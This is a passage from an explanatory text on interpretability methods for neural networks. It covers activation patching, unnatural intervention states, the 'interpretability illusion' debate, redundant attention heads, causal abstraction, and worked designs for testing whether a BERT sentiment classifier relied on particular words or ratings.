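| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
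| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday when the path followed the loop from Tuesday to Friday, whereas the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours when the path was straight.

Part of this result is almost guaranteed, because the loop passes through the average hidden states for Wednesday and Thursday, and inserting a typical Wednesday state late in the network should produce the answer "Wednesday". The reverse test is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, the states they found followed the loop fairly closely, with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. They searched only the 32 main directions in which natural states vary, which makes a match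 somewhat easier.

So there is good evidence that position along these curves controls Llama's answer, but not good evidence of how Llama works out the day. The same test would reveal little about a two-label sentiment classifier, because its output is a single probability and any continuous path from a negative to a positive hidden state passes through every probability in between.

### States the network never reaches

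When natural hidden states form a loop, a straight line through its middle passes through states that no real text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single numbers between hidden states can also produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural states for one label fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural states in practice.

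Such a state is harmless if the later layers ignore what is unusual about it. In the example with the actor, changing the second number to 500 would make the state very unusual but wouldn't affect the label. An unusual state is a problem if it activates a computation that real texts never trigger, because the output may then change exactly as predicted, but for the wrong reason.

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this happens. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), from an input x, then outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third number. The first number has no effect, and the second could have an effect but is always 0.

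When x = 1, the model's state is (1, 0, 1). If we patch in the state for x = 3, which is (3, 0, 3), only along the direction (1, 1, 0), the third number stays the same. The first two numbers add up to 1 in the original state and 3 in the other, so the patch adds 1 to each of them and gives (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3, although the patch didn't change the third number, which normally carries the input to the output.

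They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce Mary and John and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so that the next word should be "Mary". They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer so that patching it would make the model prefer "John". Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the layer's whole state increased that preference by 8%. When they deleted the component of the direction that can't influence later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Deleting that component shouldn't matter if the direction faithfully represented what the layer does.

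In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the real-world cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The tiny network supports the first objection, as Makelov and colleagues partly concede, because choosing different coordinates makes the suspicious direction look like the normal one. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss because it includes a comparison with the whole state.

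Tanyel and Ayvaz turn that comparison into a general check. For small changes, the effects of changing perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of changing the whole state. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts must have an opposing effect. On their film reviews, changing the last hidden state along a trained direction moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire state. Much of the excess came from the training objective, which rewarded ever larger effects. Training the direction to match the whole-state effect removed most of the excess.

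At the word "cherished" in a middle layer, patching the trained direction gave a share of 0.86, while patching the whole state gave only 0.10. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed 89% of the direction's effect, so the patch worked mostly by redirecting attention in a way that the natural change between the two reviews didn't. Anyone who trains a direction should report the whole-state effect beside it. If the direction's effect is much larger, it may be an illusion, so the larger effect isn't evidence of a better explanation.

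### Causes with a backup

Interventions can also miss real causes, because other parts of the network may compensate for the one removed. Kadem and Zheng describe the simplest case, in which two heads do the same job. Removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant, but removing both can change a lot.

This complicates Michel and colleagues' finding, reported by Kadem and Zheng, that most of BERT's 144 heads contribute little. Removing heads one at a time can't distinguish an idle head from one with a backup. Testing every pair would take 10,296 runs per text and could still miss functions with more than one backup. It is more practical to remove groups of heads that seem to do the same thing, such as all those that attend strongly to "waste".

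### When a map can fit anything

Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. To test this, they use causal abstraction, which maps hidden states to the algorithm's variables. One variable might record whether a review contains a negation. They change this variable, translate the result back into a hidden state, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

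The result depends on what kind of map is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always have different hidden states and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and select a hidden state that produces it. The match then comes from the map rather than the network, much as a large probe can memorise random tags.

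In their experiments too, flexible maps perfectly matched an algorithm to Pythia language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task with Mary and John. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only with a fully trained model, so restricting the map helps. But Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, since a network may store some information nonlinearly.

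Testing on new texts helps only if they differ enough from the training data. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with names from the training data but failed on sentences with names that weren't in it.

### Did the word "waste" make the review negative?

These problems suggest how to test whether a BERT classifier classified a review as negative because of the word "waste" in "what a waste of time".

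If the claim is true, replacing the word with a neutral one should make the classifier less confident. Log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are the best measure of confidence here because probabilities hardly change when the classifier is nearly certain. For example, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the log odds from about 4.6 to about 3. Before running the test, we should decide how large a drop in log odds would support the claim, say at least 1.

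To intervene, we can replace "waste" with "stretch", "length" and "period" in turn and average the results. These words keep the sentence grammatical, which avoids some of the problems with deleting a word. "What a brilliant use of time" would be a bad replacement because the praise could lower the log odds by itself.

The null hypothesis is that "waste" matters no more than an ordinary word. To test this, we choose 19 other words in the review that express no opinion, such as "camera", and replace each with similar neutral words. If the null hypothesis is right, "waste" has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest drop. This holds only if we picked "waste" before seeing any of the drops.

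Suppose that replacing "waste" lowers the log odds of "negative" from 4.6 to 3, while no other replacement lowers them by more than 0.5. The claim then passes the test, but the probability of "negative" is still 0.95, so the word contributed to the label but wasn't decisive. The same result would refute the claim that the model would have classified the review as positive without "waste".

If replacing "waste" lowers the log odds no more than replacing "camera", that casts doubt on the claim, but other remarks in the review may be enough to produce the same classification without "waste". To test this, we should replace the remarks about leaving the theater and going to sleep with neutral ones and repeat the whole comparison. If replacing "waste" now has a large effect, the word was one of several sufficient reasons for the classification. If it still has no more effect than replacing the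 comparison words, we should reject the claim.

We can't tell from one review whether the classifier reacts to "waste" in general. To find out, we need new reviews, preferably from another website, that include phrases like "not a waste of time" and "toxic waste". If "waste" makes the classifier's prediction more negative even in these phrases, it is reacting to the word rather than to the criticism the word usually expresses.

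A claim that attention to a word influenced the label needs a separate test from a claim about the word itself. Suppose one head's heatmap highlights "waste". We can set that attention weight to zero, rescale the rest of the row as Serrano and Smith did, and let the later layers run normally. For comparison, we do the same to equally large weights on other words. If the label's score drops no more for "waste" than for the other words, we repeat the test on all the heads that attend to "waste" at once. If there is still no difference, we should reject the claim about attention, even if the separate test showed that the word influenced the label.

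### Did the ratings make the cluster negative?

The same steps work for a claim based on a t-SNE plot, such as the claim that the classifier labeled the reviews in the small cluster negative because of their low ratings.

If the claim is true, changing "3 out of 10" to "9 out of 10" will lower the log odds of "negative". We should compare this with a similar change unrelated to quality, such as changing "3 friends" to "9 friends". If both changes have about the same effect, even after we neutralise the other criticism in the reviews, we should reject the claim. New reviews should include ratings in other formats, such as "3/10" and "one star".

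We should also change the ratings in negative reviews outside the cluster. If the log odds fall just as much there, the classifier uses ratings but doesn't handle the reviews in the cluster differently.

We can also use distances in the original space to check where the changed reviews' hidden states end up. If they move away from the cluster while the log odds stay the same, the cluster reflects the ratings, but the classifier doesn't use the ratings to choose the label, as with the actor in the two-number example.

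To test whether the cluster's position affects the label, we can subtract the difference between its average hidden state and that of the other negative reviews from the hidden state of each review in the cluster. In the last layer, we can calculate the effect without an experiment, from the dot product of this difference with w₊ − w₋. In an earlier layer, we run the remaining layers on the shifted states and compare the change in log odds with the change produced by random shifts of the same length. If random shifts change the log odds just as much, the direction that separates the cluster has no special influence on the label. We should also check that the shifted states are about as close to natural states as natural states are to one another.
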